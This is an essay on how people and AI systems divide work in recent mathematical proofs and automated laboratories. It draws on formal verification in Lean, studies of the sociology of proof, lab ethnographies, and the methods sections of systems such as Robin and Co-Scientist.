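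The invariant subspace problem concerns operators, rules that move the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. It asks whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (a space with lengths and angles) maps some smaller closed part of the space into itself. An internal Anthropic model built one that does not. The construction, outlined in Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026), joins larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces on which repeated application of the operator takes every point to zero, and adds small disturbances so that the pieces have a limit in infinite dimensions. The paper, signed by Claude, is only five pages long (Antipov, *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, 2026). Anthropic's researchers read it, confirmed the argument and improved the presentation.

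Google DeepMind's result is about number systems in which a number can break down into primes in more than one way. The class group measures how far such a system is from having unique factorization. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted that part of this group, the 5-torsion, has an average size of exactly 2 across the imaginary quadratic fields. Mathematicians had proved the matching statement for 3 in 1971, but for 5 they could not even show that the average was finite. A team of AI agents called Cogentic proved the prediction for 5 in a 191-page paper. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), the agents made both the initial discovery and the later advances, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano. 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题* (2026) names Pagano as the only human collaborator and says that Cogentic also wrote the Lean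 version of the proof end to end.

In the fourth case, people did more of the later work. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The obvious methods take about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and computer scientists had long assumed that no method could bring the exponent below 2. An internal Anthropic model proved that one could. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, both specialists in such problems, simplified and strengthened the proof and published it in October 2026 as *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, with an exponent of 1.9992.

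In all four cases mathematicians had posed the question years before, and a company gave it to a model. The same holds for the 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined them in *On mass-produced math* and report that the company had given its model about 4,000 open problems. But a model can end up answering a different question. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that a member of staff asked Claude in the summer to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it improved a longstanding bound on a related problem. It was sceptical of its finding and continued after some encouraging prompts. A person chose the starting point and kept the work going, but nobody had asked for the theorem that resulted.

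### What a formal check leaves to people

A kernel can check whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but not whether that statement is the one mathematicians had in mind. The invariant subspace problem, for example, asks for a subspace that is closed, meaning that it contains the limits of its own sequences. If the formal statement left out the word "closed", the problem would be easy. One could start from any point other than zero, apply the operator repeatedly, and collect all finite sums of multiples of the starting point and the results. The operator maps this collection into itself, and in infinite dimensions the collection never fills the whole space, so every operator has an invariant subspace of this weaker kind.

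The word "Hilbert" matters as much, because a formal statement about Banach spaces would have repeated a known result. In the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read built operators without closed invariant subspaces on Banach spaces, a wider class that need not have angles.

Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) unfolded every definition in the Lean statement and confirmed that the space is a Hilbert space and the subspaces are closed. When the auditors deleted the condition "closed", Lean rejected the proof, as it should. They also rebuilt the proof from its source files, ran it through three kernels written in different programming languages, and found that it uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Separately, the mathematician Cătălin Badea wrote a walkthrough of the construction for human readers.

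At first, outsiders could not check the formal proof of the Cohen–Lenstra result. DeepMind reported that the main theorems had passed Lean, but *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) found the code still unpublished on 5 December. Without it, other mathematicians could read the 261 pages of ordinary proof across the two papers, but they could not see what statement Lean's kernel had accepted. The formal check therefore settled the matter only for DeepMind, and everyone else had to rely on a spokesman. Leech and colleagues count complete Lean certificates for 42% of the results in OpenAI's October release. Four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

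People also decide whether a true statement matters. For a list of a million numbers, an exponent of 1.9992 instead of 2 saves about 1% of the steps, before counting any overhead in the new method, which is too little to be useful in practice. Theorists care because they had used the old assumption to argue that many other problems have no fast solution, and those arguments have lost their support. Mathematicians do not always agree on such judgements. When an Anthropic model produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a question from 1939 about when certain functions can run in reverse, the mathematician Andrew Blumberg said that it "tells us essentially nothing", according to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery*. He reasoned that machines are good at searching through large numbers of formulas.

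Understanding a proof takes longer than checking it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen describes receiving an AI proof of a problem that Yuen had left open in 2016. Yuen presumed the proof was correct, since there was supposedly a Lean version, but expected to need time to digest it and found the accompanying account of the model's reasoning "interesting but opaque". Lean's kernel can detect a false step, but only someone like Yuen can notice that the method would work on another problem or that it came from an earlier paper.

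Credit is another matter that Lean cannot settle. An OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can break down, and Lean certified the proof. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused the company of taking up the problem after learning of a method that he and Levent Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denied it. Kopalnia Wiedzy's *Sztuczna inteligencja dokonuje odkryć* summarises the terms OpenAI has set for its later results. Under these terms, the company claims no academic credit for what its internal models find. Outside scholars who organise the work of understanding a result are unpaid, sign no secrecy agreements, and are responsible for tracing the earlier ideas it draws on.

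Earlier in the year, DeepMind's researchers wrote the final version of every paper themselves, even when an AI system had supplied all the mathematics, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't*. They reasoned that whoever signs a paper takes responsibility for it, including its citations, and they wanted that to be a person. Claude's signature on the invariant subspace paper departs from that rule, though readers will still have to complain to Anthropic if the paper misdescribes earlier work.

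### Proof as a social process

The computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis would have expected trouble with all of this. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), they argued against colleagues who wanted to prove computer programs correct the way mathematicians prove theorems. They said mathematicians believe a theorem because other people have read the proof, explained it to students, found simpler versions and used the result elsewhere without contradiction, not because somebody has derived it from axioms. They thought proofs about programs were too long and dull for anyone to read, so these proofs would never earn that kind of trust.

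One of their examples was a dispute between an American and a Japanese group of topologists, who had announced contradictory results about the same object. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. The dispute shifted in the Americans' favor when a third group produced a proof that agreed with their result.

A similar conflict exists over invariant subspaces. According to the audit, two preprints from 2023, one of them by Enflo, claim that every bounded operator on a separable Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace, which contradicts the Claude counterexample. This time nobody has to wait for a third group, because the counterexample has passed three kernels and the preprints have passed none. It is no longer true that a proof must win its readers' trust before anyone should believe the theorem, since a proof that hardly anyone has read can now deserve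 more confidence than one that experts have studied for years.

Two of their other claims have lasted better. They argued that what people want from a program is informal while the program is formal, so the step from one to the other must be informal. Matching a Lean statement to the question mathematicians asked poses the same problem. They were also right that a theorem becomes useful through the work of other mathematicians. *Some applications of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis to class groups* (2026), a paper in number theory, already uses a result that is evidently OpenAI's without qualification, writing that a bound for cubic fields "follows immediately" from it and another theorem. Lean made it safe to rely on the result in this way, but number theorists had to find the use for it.

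The sociologist Donald MacKenzie wrote the history of these arguments in *Mechanizing Proof* (2001). He distinguished formal proof, a chain of steps that a machine can check, from the rigorous argument that persuades a mathematician, and showed that different groups trusted different kinds of proof. His best-known case is VIPER, a microprocessor that British defence scientists designed for uses where a failure could kill people. Its promoters advertised it as mathematically proved, but critics said the proof did not reach all the way from the chip's specification down to its circuits. A company that had bought the right to sell VIPER sued the Ministry of Defence in 1991, claiming that the proof did not amount to what the advertising implied, but went into liquidation before a court could decide.

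Although disagreement about whether machine checking counts as proof has faded a good deal since MacKenzie wrote, his account of how trust shifts from one thing to another still holds. Readers of the Claude paper need not trust its author, but they do trust the kernels and Mathlib, the shared library that defines terms such as "Hilbert space" for Lean. The audit includes the caveat that its conclusion would fail if either were unsound. Many people have built on Mathlib's definitions and would have run into trouble if the definitions were wrong. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described this kind of social process, which now applies to a library that thousands of proofs share.

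### Slezak and Collins after 2026

Slezak's third premise is much stronger than it was. Machines have found theorems that nobody knew, and a kernel has confirmed them without relying on a community. His second premise has become weaker, though, because a language model is far less isolated than BACON was. It learned mathematics from what mathematicians wrote. Yuen noticed that the AI proof starts where Yuen's own paper stopped, and gets further with techniques "probably known, in some collective fashion, to operator theorists and functional analysts". Slezak needed one machine that was both isolated and original, but BACON, which was nearly isolated, found nothing new, and the models of 2026 that find new things carry a large part of a community's knowledge.

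Collins's position has weakened too. In lecture slides from 2016, he still held that computers would not match human performance until people could embed them in social life, but he conceded that this critique "may be" becoming less secure. In his view, a search engine could not tell which sources deserve trust, an ability scientists acquire by knowing the people in their field. In mathematics, the kernel removes much of the need for this ability, because a proof that passes is sound no matter who sent it. Mathematicians still need it to judge whether a problem is worth solving, and experimental scientists need it as much as ever. A chemist who receives a surprising spectrum has no kernel to check it, and must still know whose samples are usually clean and who tends to overload the instrument.

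## What observers found in automated laboratories

A chemist who works alongside colleagues learns which of them tend to overload the instrument. Once a robot does the loading, somebody has to learn the robot's typical faults instead, and a few researchers have watched or interviewed scientists doing this. Most of these studies are of biology laboratories, which were using robots to move small amounts of liquid long before anyone built AI agents. Observers see things that published papers leave out, such as who repairs a failed run and what they look at first. But each study covers only a few places, so it is poor evidence of how common its findings are.

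### A postdoc and her robot

Sellers of laboratory robots and British policymakers promised that automation would save researchers time, allow larger experiments, make results easier to reproduce, help laboratories compete for grants and lead to new products. *Amphibious researchers* (Mellingwood 2019), a doctoral thesis at the University of Edinburgh, compares these promises with what happened in two British university laboratories. Mellingwood worked from a desk in the "Rhodes Lab" for several periods of two or three months, starting in autumn 2015, but could visit the "Assemblers Lab", a new centre for making DNA, for only a few days at a time. Mellingwood interviewed eleven people across the two laboratories and changed the names of the laboratories and everyone in them.

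The Rhodes Lab had about ten years' experience with robots. On its platform, two robot arms moved plastic plates, each with 96 or 384 small wells, between machines. One machine filled the wells, another kept them warm, and a third, the plate reader, estimated how many cells each well held by measuring how cloudy it was. "Rosalyn", a postdoctoral researcher, used the platform to study how yeast grows when it switches from one food to another.

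Sometimes the yeast clumped at the bottom of the wells, which made the plate reader's growth figures too high or too low. When Rosalyn saw odd figures, she took the plate out, held it above eye level and looked for cloudy wells. When working by hand, she prevented clumps by putting the pipette tip into the corner of the well at an angle, drawing the liquid up and releasing it several times, and tapping the tip against the side. Previous users had programmed the robot to lower its tips straight into the centre, where it had sometimes sucked up the whole sample of cells. Rosalyn rewrote the program to aim off-centre and used a gentle shake in place of the tap.

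By hand, she could give extra mixing to the wells that looked worst, but the robot could not do this because it moved all its tips the same way. When the clumps came back, she suspected the plates and ordered a brand with a differently shaped well. This was risky because an earlier change of brand had made some of the robot's programs crash halfway through.

Mellingwood calls Rosalyn's skill "fingertip-feeling" and people like her "amphibious", since they understand both wet cells and dry machines. Her skill is a form of tacit knowledge, like that of Harry Collins's laser builders, but here it let her notice a fault as well as build something that worked. People who had used the robot before her had decided that it should aim for the centre. Rosalyn could overrule that decision because she could write the program, and she could tell what was wrong because she had pipetted yeast herself. Someone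 who had only pressed the start button would have seen the same odd figures but had no manual technique to copy.

At its best, the robot delivered one of the promised benefits. In one successful setup, it ran for 42 hours without a break and took a reading every twenty minutes, for a total of 126 rounds of measurement. In each round, an arm lifted the plate's lid to let in air, replaced it and carried the plate to the reader. Rosalyn ran these experiments overnight and at weekends, when nobody was there. But failures were common, and much of the laboratory's work was not repetitive enough to automate.

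Rosalyn also spent much of her day on work the robot could not do. She walked between an office, the robot room, a bench one floor up and a basement storeroom. The storeroom opened for an hour twice each weekday, and researchers could reach it only by lift. The platform still ran on Windows XP because the team feared that an upgrade would break it. It had no connection to the university network, so they carried the data to their desks on USB sticks. A paper about yeast would not normally mention these details.

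At the Assemblers Lab, the team was still setting up its machines. "Alex", its programmer, wanted to automate everything on the platform because the centre had five staff and its competitors had fifty or sixty. He would write new scripts for a week or two and then, ideally, spend a week turning them into functions that others could reuse. His colleague "Ian" was more cautious. He pointed out that a person can empty a 96-well plate by turning it upside down over a sink, while the robot has to suck the liquid out of eight wells at a time, which takes twelve rounds, and then needs somewhere to put it. The centre ran no customer jobs while Mellingwood was visiting, so any time savings from automation were still a forecast.

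"Peter", an automation specialist whom Mellingwood interviewed in 2016, explained why some researchers prefer small, slow robots. Their users stay in "monitoring, mothering mode", he said, and can notice errors, such as an air bubble seen through the viewer. Others in the industry dismissed such machines as toys, but Peter had seen users of the large ones put on white coats to carry away five-litre bottles of waste, a job he compared to cleaning a urinal.

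### More samples, more checking

*The digitalisation paradox of everyday scientific labour* (Ribeiro, Meckin, Balmer and Shapira, 2023) draws on observation, interviews and a survey in synthetic biology, a field in which researchers redesign organisms to give them new abilities. The scientists in the study spent time checking, sharing and standardising data, and preparing, repairing and supervising robots, although people often expect robots and data analysis to free scientists from routine work. Ribeiro and colleagues call these tasks "mundane knowledge work".

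The study describes two ways in which work persists in automated laboratories. The University of Manchester's summary, *How are everyday scientific practices influenced by automation and digitalization?*, defines "amplification" as an increase in the labour time that tasks require, and "diversification" as a change in the types of task. Ribeiro writes in The Conversation that amplification occurred because the robots could test more hypotheses, and more small variations on each, which produced far more data to check. Diversification came from new jobs, such as "training" a robot to do an experiment that people had done by hand.

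Suppose a student pipettes 24 samples a week and spends five minutes checking each result, or two hours in all. If a robot raises the number to 960 and a script cuts each check to thirty seconds, the student spends eight hours a week on checking, plus any time the robot needs, and gets forty times as many results. That may be worthwhile, but it depends on the value of the extra results, which an observer cannot judge from how the student spends the week.

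According to Ribeiro, managers often did not see the work of tending machines and data, because they spent less time in the laboratory and because science mostly rewards papers and grants. The people who did this work rated their own workload as higher than their managers did, but they were neither better paid nor more autonomous. So in these laboratories, the people best placed to notice a bad measurement often lacked the power to stop the project. This was already true of technicians in Latour's day, but more of the work that reveals errors now consists of tending machines and data.

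Both studies predate AI agents that can write a robot's program from a plain-language request. Such an agent might now do much of what Alex did, and perhaps rewrite the mixing routine as Rosalyn did, but it would still have to learn that the yeast was clumping. In the Rhodes Lab, that information came partly from the plate reader, whose figures an agent could read, and partly from a person holding up a plate.

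### Three ways of arranging judgement

As scientists delegate more work, they exercise their own judgement at different points in the research. In fieldwork that began in 2011, Lee observed a bioscience laboratory that works with large datasets, interviewed researchers elsewhere and read their documents. He found that scientists argue about how much judgement to leave to machines, and he sorts their preferences into three styles.

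In the "concentrated" style, researchers get to know a few specimens very well. Lee describes scientists studying how animals regrow limbs, who photograph each animal every day for weeks, scan it and build three-dimensional models. These researchers trust data they have handled themselves and worry that an algorithm will process it too much. The Nobel Prize-winning geneticist Barbara McClintock worked this way with individual maize plants.

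The "panoramic" style suits laboratories with too many samples for anyone to know individually. A scientist in one of them told Lee that algorithms removed noise introduced by the machines and adjusted the samples so that the team could compare them. He could not easily say what was noise and what was data, but the laboratory needed a working answer. Researchers in these laboratories worry about leaving in bias and noise. They use their judgement to choose and adjust the algorithm, and rarely look at a single sample.

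In the "emergent" style, which is used in machine learning, researchers prepare data so that a program can find a pattern in it. They then test the program on a "ground truth" dataset, cases whose answers they treat as known. A computer scientist with thirty years' experience told Lee that 85% of machine learning is work on data, though he admitted he was exaggerating. His image model, meant to detect depression in mothers' faces, had also grouped the images by the actors' faces, although nobody had told it to. Researchers working in this style decide which examples the program learns from and what counts as success, and they worry that it will fit those examples too closely or too loosely.

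Lee presents these styles as simplified types and says real laboratories mix all three. His descriptions are also partly composites. He built the limb example from an interviewee's published paper and the machine-learning example from several conversations. The descriptions are good evidence of what scientists disagree about, but they cannot show how many laboratories favour each style.

The styles also help to explain Lee's point that a laboratory that takes in an algorithm, a dataset or a trained model also takes in choices that people made elsewhere. The ground truth is one of the less visible of those choices. Suppose that a laboratory wants to count dead cells in microscope images and downloads a model from another group. That group asked three experts to label every cell and kept only the cells on which all three agreed. On cells like those, the model is right 95% of the time. In the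 new laboratory's images, a fifth of the cells are hard to classify, and on these the model does no better than a coin toss. Its accuracy there is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%

Nobody in the new laboratory decided to leave out the difficult cells, and if they test the model on the other group's images, they will get 95% again. To discover the problem, they would have to check some of their own cells another way, for example with a dye that stains dead ones. Somebody would probably do that without being asked in the concentrated style, but in the emergent style it happens only if someone thinks to include it in the test.

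Lee mostly followed models where scientists use them. For *Pixels and Weights*, Engdahl went to computer vision laboratories to study how researchers develop models and construct benchmark datasets. Engdahl treats both as practical work that people do together in a particular place. A biologist who downloads the finished model doesn't see that work.

Lee also argues that AI continues an older practice. Even a laboratory that runs on AI depends on people somewhere else to turn samples into data. Epidemiologists and quantitative sociologists have long analysed data that others collected, and Lee traces this arrangement back to the statistics of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. He accepts that some things have changed, since new tools alter what scientists can find out, and some biologists complain that their colleagues now settle for correlations instead of looking for causes.

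The argument is convincing for a model that classifies cells, because people still choose the question, collect the examples and decide what to do with the answer. It applies less well to an AI agent that proposes a cause, writes the protocol and sends it to a technician. Such an agent can start new data collection, which a nineteenth-century table of figures could not do. Lee's fieldwork concerned algorithms and machine-learning models, and his conclusion that there has been no wholesale change in the biosciences "yet" leaves open the possibility that agents could bring one.

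### Gloves, clean rooms and rats

Much experimental work happens away from a computer. In *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked why AI had made little difference there. They interviewed twelve people who do hands-on research, mostly in the United States and a few in Britain and Switzerland, and visited their workplaces where they could. The participants had two to twenty-eight years' experience and included neuroscientists, a biochemist, developers of fuel for nuclear fusion and a researcher who studies wild primates. Five used AI every day and eight used it for programming, but nearly all at a desk.

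The barrier participants mentioned most often was the consequences of a mistake. One doctoral student implants sensors in the brains of rats. Training the animals takes six months, building the devices takes three, and an operation usually lasts about eight hours. If a wrong answer from a chatbot killed a rat, he would lose all of that work. He weighed the time AI saves against the time lost when it is wrong. For example, if an answer saves one hour and a lost animal represents 500 hours of work, asking is worthwhile only if fewer than one answer in 500 leads to a death. He would need good evidence that any adviser, human or not, was that reliable. A fusion scientist who might get only ten chances to take a measurement said that people in his field were more comfortable trusting another person.

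Other obstacles were physical. The fusion laboratory bans phones, laptops and paper notebooks from its clean room, because they could contaminate it. The biochemist follows a laminated protocol that she can spray clean at the end of the day. Wi-Fi signals can interfere with the electrodes in a rat's brain, and a bright screen can distract a chimpanzee.

The third barrier was tacit knowledge. Participants doubted that AI could match an expert who handles a fuel capsule by feel or improvises equipment at a remote volcano. Hou and colleagues add that text-based systems cannot have learned such knowledge, because hardly anyone writes it down, and that even video would not capture how a capsule feels. A gripper with force sensors might record some of it, but someone would still have to judge which grips were good.

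Participants sometimes used AI away from the desk. While building an apparatus in the field, the primate researcher asked ChatGPT aloud which blade would cut acrylic glass. A psychologist was about to cancel a day of experiments because of a faulty graphics card until ChatGPT gave her a list of possible causes and workarounds. Both wanted help with a trade they had never learned, and both could soon see whether the advice worked. The rat surgeon could not, and this difference explains the three researchers' choices about using AI at least as well as any general trust or distrust of it.

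Hou and colleagues asked participants to design an ideal assistant. The participants mostly chose background help and wanted to keep the research itself for themselves. Their sketches included systems to track the state of equipment across several rooms, maintain the laboratory's shared knowledge, watch for tiredness or shaking hands, scout field sites and lift heavy things.

The work was too delicate for the interviewers to watch live, so participants walked them through it with their tools in hand. Most participants were early in their careers, and strong opponents of AI had probably not volunteered. Their comments about clean rooms should hold however good the models become, until someone builds a device that can go inside. Better systems could change their views on errors and tacit knowledge, which were based on the chatbots they had tried.

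### Who gets the alert at night

Self-driving laboratories need fewer people on site, but someone still has to be on call. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* (2026) describes a night in Berkeley's A-Lab, where robots mix powders, bake them and scan them with x-rays, and an AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next round. According to the magazine, the A-Lab works at about 100 times the speed of a human researcher. When a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, the work stops and a sleeping graduate student gets an e-mail and a Slack message. The student can log in from bed, look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem. In the lab's early days, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

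This journalist's account does not include how often students wake up or how many runs they save. But the faults it lists all stop the line, as a jammed rack does, so a program can detect them and message the student on call, who can rescue the run. If the software misreads an x-ray pattern, the line keeps running and the agent plans the next experiment from the wrong result. The student gets no message and may find the mistake only by reading the results in the morning. Similarly, the photocopier that Lucy Suchman studied could detect a closed cover but not its users' confusion.

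The magazine also reports that people in the A-Lab set the direction of inquiry and decide what to test next, which seems to conflict with having an agent propose the next round. Perhaps people choose the target and the agent chooses the steps towards it. None of the studies above followed such an agent at work, but an observer who stayed for a few months, as Mellingwood did, could record how often people reject its proposals.

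Engineers who build these laboratories have begun to work on how people can step in when automation fails. Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, place the A-Lab at the fourth of five levels of autonomy, where machines design, run and analyse experiments with minimal human intervention. They write that current designs often assume near-perfect automation. At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, they fitted a robot arm with a wrist camera and connected it to a three-dimensional mouse so that a person at a workstation could take over.

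Wu and colleagues staged three faults for volunteers to repair: the robot had stopped while moving a glass vial, a vial holder was missing, or the robot had dropped a vial, which the operator had to pick up at a tilt. Volunteers finished faster and rotated the robot's arm less when they steered it with a central knob and tilted it with separate keys than when the knob did both. The study was small, and the researchers call it exploratory. Because they staged the faults, it tested whether people could repair a fault they knew about, not whether they would notice one. Wu and colleagues also intend the controls for non-experts, so someone with no training in chemistry could put a dropped vial back in its holder without knowing whether its contents were still fit to use.

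In *Automating care by self-maintainability for full laboratory automation* (2025), Ochiai, Tahara-Arai and colleagues want to remove most of the work people do to keep an automated laboratory going, which they call "care". It includes restocking, cleaning, scheduling and dealing with errors, as well as small adaptations, such as splitting a 200-microlitre portion into two of 100 because the machine cannot handle the larger one. They argue that the need for care limits automated laboratories to repetitive experiments, since people must prepare each new kind of run by trial and error.

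Ochiai and colleagues propose a laboratory that maintains itself, roughly as a living cell does. A scientist would give a general instruction, such as to replace the growth medium when cells cover 80% of the dish. Software would then work out the details, with separate modules for the scientist's requirements, the containers and supplies, and the machines. If a plate fell on the floor, the system would ask whether to continue with the others and drop the steps that no longer applied. They do not report a working laboratory of this kind.

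Such a laboratory would free the graduate student from the night shift, and its sensors might catch faults while no one was awake. But it would also take over many small decisions, including which experiment gets a machine first. Rosalyn learned that her yeast was clumping by caring for it herself. Ochiai and colleagues propose that the system should log its critical decisions and let people step in or confirm them. For someone in her position, the log would also need to keep slightly odd readings that did not stop any work, because she would no longer be holding the plates up to look.

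## What people still did in discoveries credited to AI systems

When an AI agent takes part in a whole study, the best evidence of who did what is the researchers' own account of their system. The methods section is usually the most useful part because it gives the details other scientists need to repeat the work, such as the doses, the cell lines and sometimes the prompts. Readers can often work out from these who chose what. Announcements of the same work tend to leave these details out.

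*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that King's group built to study yeast genes, as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge by repeatedly forming hypotheses and testing them in experiments.

### Six systems

Robin, a system from the San Francisco research organisation FutureHouse, reads the literature, proposes drugs for a disease and analyses the data that people bring back from the laboratory. The preprint *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system led the researchers to a possible treatment for a common form of blindness. *Nature* published a later version in May 2026, on the same day as a paper on Google's Co-Scientist. Co-Scientist is a group of agents, built on Google's Gemini models, that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng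 and colleagues (2025) had it suggest existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer.

The system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden builds on Eve, the robot that followed Adam. It develops and tests ideas about how nutrients change the way yeast copes with stress (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*). AutoDNA, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, plans and runs DNA experiments on more than twenty kinds of instrument (中村, 2026, *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか*). OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected a GPT-5 model to Ginkgo's automated laboratory to look for cheaper recipes for making protein without living cells, which took more than 36,000 reactions. In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins*, Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues (2026)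 set up a team of agents to run experiments on a diamond, with one agent acting as principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project.

| System | Choosing the question | Designing the test | Carrying it out | Reading the result | Accepting it as a fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | both | both | person | both | person |
| Co-Scientist (leukaemia drugs) | both | both | person | person | person |
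| Chalmers yeast system | both | machine | both | both | person |
| AutoDNA | person | machine | both | machine | person |
| OpenAI–Ginkgo | person | machine | both | machine | person |
| Quantum-sensing agents | machine | machine | machine | machine | both |

"Both" means that people and software each made choices or did work that shaped the step. "Machine" steps could still be subject to safety checks and to limits that people set in advance. The last column shows who vouched for the claim at publication, because other laboratories decide later whether to accept it. The AutoDNA row relies on press accounts of the *Nature* paper, which give less detail about who made each choice.

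### Robin, from a disease to a drug

People and AI systems can divide research work in very different ways, even within one project, as Robin shows. FutureHouse's researchers began by choosing a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which is a leading cause of irreversible sight loss and has few treatments. They had also written prompts directing Robin's models to look for tests on cultured cells, preferably simple ones that give quick results, and for single drugs that a laboratory can buy. These choices excluded new molecules and treatments that work only in a living eye before Robin had read any papers.

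Robin then reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might drive the disease, with a test for each. A second language model compared the proposals in pairs and ranked them. The top-ranked proposal involved the layer of cells behind the retina that swallows debris from the light-sensing cells. Robin suggested looking for drugs that make this layer clear more debris. It pursued this idea automatically, and no later experiment tested the other nine.

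After reviewing about 400 more papers, Robin had a list of 30 drugs. To rank them, the judging model compared 300 of the 435 possible pairs, picked at random. People influenced this ranking indirectly. Specialists had compared some of Robin's proposals, and another model had turned their preferences into the judging model's prompt. On average, 7.25 of the judging model's top ten drugs were also in the specialists' top ten.

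The team tested the top five drug candidates. One was a combination of two drugs, although the prompt had asked for single drugs, so either the model didn't follow the prompt or somebody paired them later. Robin had suggested feeding the cells labelled fragments of light-sensing cells, the material they clear in the eye. The researchers used fluorescent *E. coli* beads instead because those were available. The beads light up inside a cell that has swallowed them, so the researchers could measure uptake, but a drug that helps cells swallow beads might not help them clear the debris that matters in the disease.

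One drug, Y-27632, increased uptake. Ghareeb and colleagues later traced Robin's choice of the drug to one paper, which had already shown the effect in cells from human donors. Robin proposed a follow-up experiment to see which genes the drug switched on. People did the experiment and prepared the data. Robin's analysis agent, Finch, then found that a gene for a protein that pumps fats out of cells had become three times as active.

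For the second round, Robin proposed new drugs and the team tested ten. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. Finch found that it raised uptake to 7.5 times the untreated level, but a person who analysed the same data found 1.75 times. Both show an increase, but most biologists would be much more excited by the first. Ghareeb and colleagues say the two methods were similar except that the person also subtracted background signal, which turned out to be minimal, so that step does not explain the gap. They report the larger figure as the result and put the smaller one in brackets.

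The comparison between the two drugs is also weak because the team used the highest concentration the literature offered for each. It tested ripasudil at 100 micromolar and Y-27632 at 20, so ripasudil did better at five times the concentration. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that a definitive comparison needs more doses. The researchers also helped Finch with its analysis by telling it in the prompt which control well to use for setting thresholds, recommending a statistical test and describing the chart it should draw.

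FutureHouse's announcement made a stronger claim than the preprint supports. In *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) wrote that people did the physical experiments "but the intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven." They also wrote that the team tested ten drugs in the first round, where the preprint gives five. Robin chose the mechanism, proposed the drugs and suggested the follow-up, which is much of what a scientist would want credit for. People chose the disease, the kind of test, the number of drugs, the beads and the doses, and decided when to stop.

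### What "autonomous" and "closed loop" leave open

King writes that a self-driving laboratory works autonomously "within a defined experimental domain", and its loop is closed because each round's results determine the next experiment. Calling a laboratory autonomous or closed-loop does not specify who defined that domain. An incubator's thermostat also runs a closed loop, reading the temperature and switching the heater on or off, but it does not choose the target of 37 °C.

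Ghareeb and colleagues write that Robin can fully automate "the key intellectual steps" of science, and they also call their approach "semi-autonomous" and "lab-in-the-loop". "Lab-in-the-loop" here means that people do the experiments and upload the data. All three descriptions can be accurate, since the first is about ideas and the other two are about the whole process. A reader who sees only the first could easily assume that nobody worked in the laboratory.

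An AI system called an "agent" can make fewer choices than the name suggests. In the first version of Robin, an agent decided which tool to use next. It almost always used the tools in the same order, so the researchers replaced it with a fixed script, though models still generated the ideas.

In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review, Zhu and Cai (2026) point out that people call a system "more agentic" when it has a better model, better software around the model, longer tasks, or access to more consequential equipment. None of these implies the others. Zhu and Cai propose asking separately what a system may do without permission, how long it keeps pursuing a goal, and how directly its actions affect the world. By these standards, Robin did much of the reasoning but had authority only to recommend. AutoDNA could move samples and run instruments, but only to carry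 out what somebody had typed. Asking which of the two is more autonomous makes little sense without specifying whether the question is about ideas or actions.

Researchers often qualify the word "autonomous" themselves. The Chalmers announcement *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) quotes King, the study's senior author, saying that people "remain essential for defining research priorities". According to Nature Asia, the Robin and Co-Scientist teams both emphasise that a scientist would always be in the loop. That phrase is also vague, since it could describe a person who rewrites the plan or one who reads the final summary.

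### Goals, candidate lists and measures of success

People can shape a result a great deal before and after the loop runs. In Co-Scientist's first leukaemia test, Gottweis and colleagues limited the search to a curated list of 2,300 approved drugs. They showed the 30 top-ranked candidates to oncologists, who chose five for the laboratory, and three of the five slowed the growth of leukaemia cells. The result depended on the list, the ranking and the oncologists, whose contributions the experiment could not separate. One of the three drugs, binimetinib, had already been tried in patients whose leukaemia had resisted other treatment, with little effect. Co-Scientist suggested giving it earlier in the disease.

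Gottweis and colleagues then wanted to see what the system would propose "without oversight". It ranked drugs that nobody had tried against this leukaemia, with no feedback from specialists. Specialists then reviewed the output and picked three drugs to test, one of which, KIRA6, worked. "Without oversight" therefore describes only how the system produced the list.

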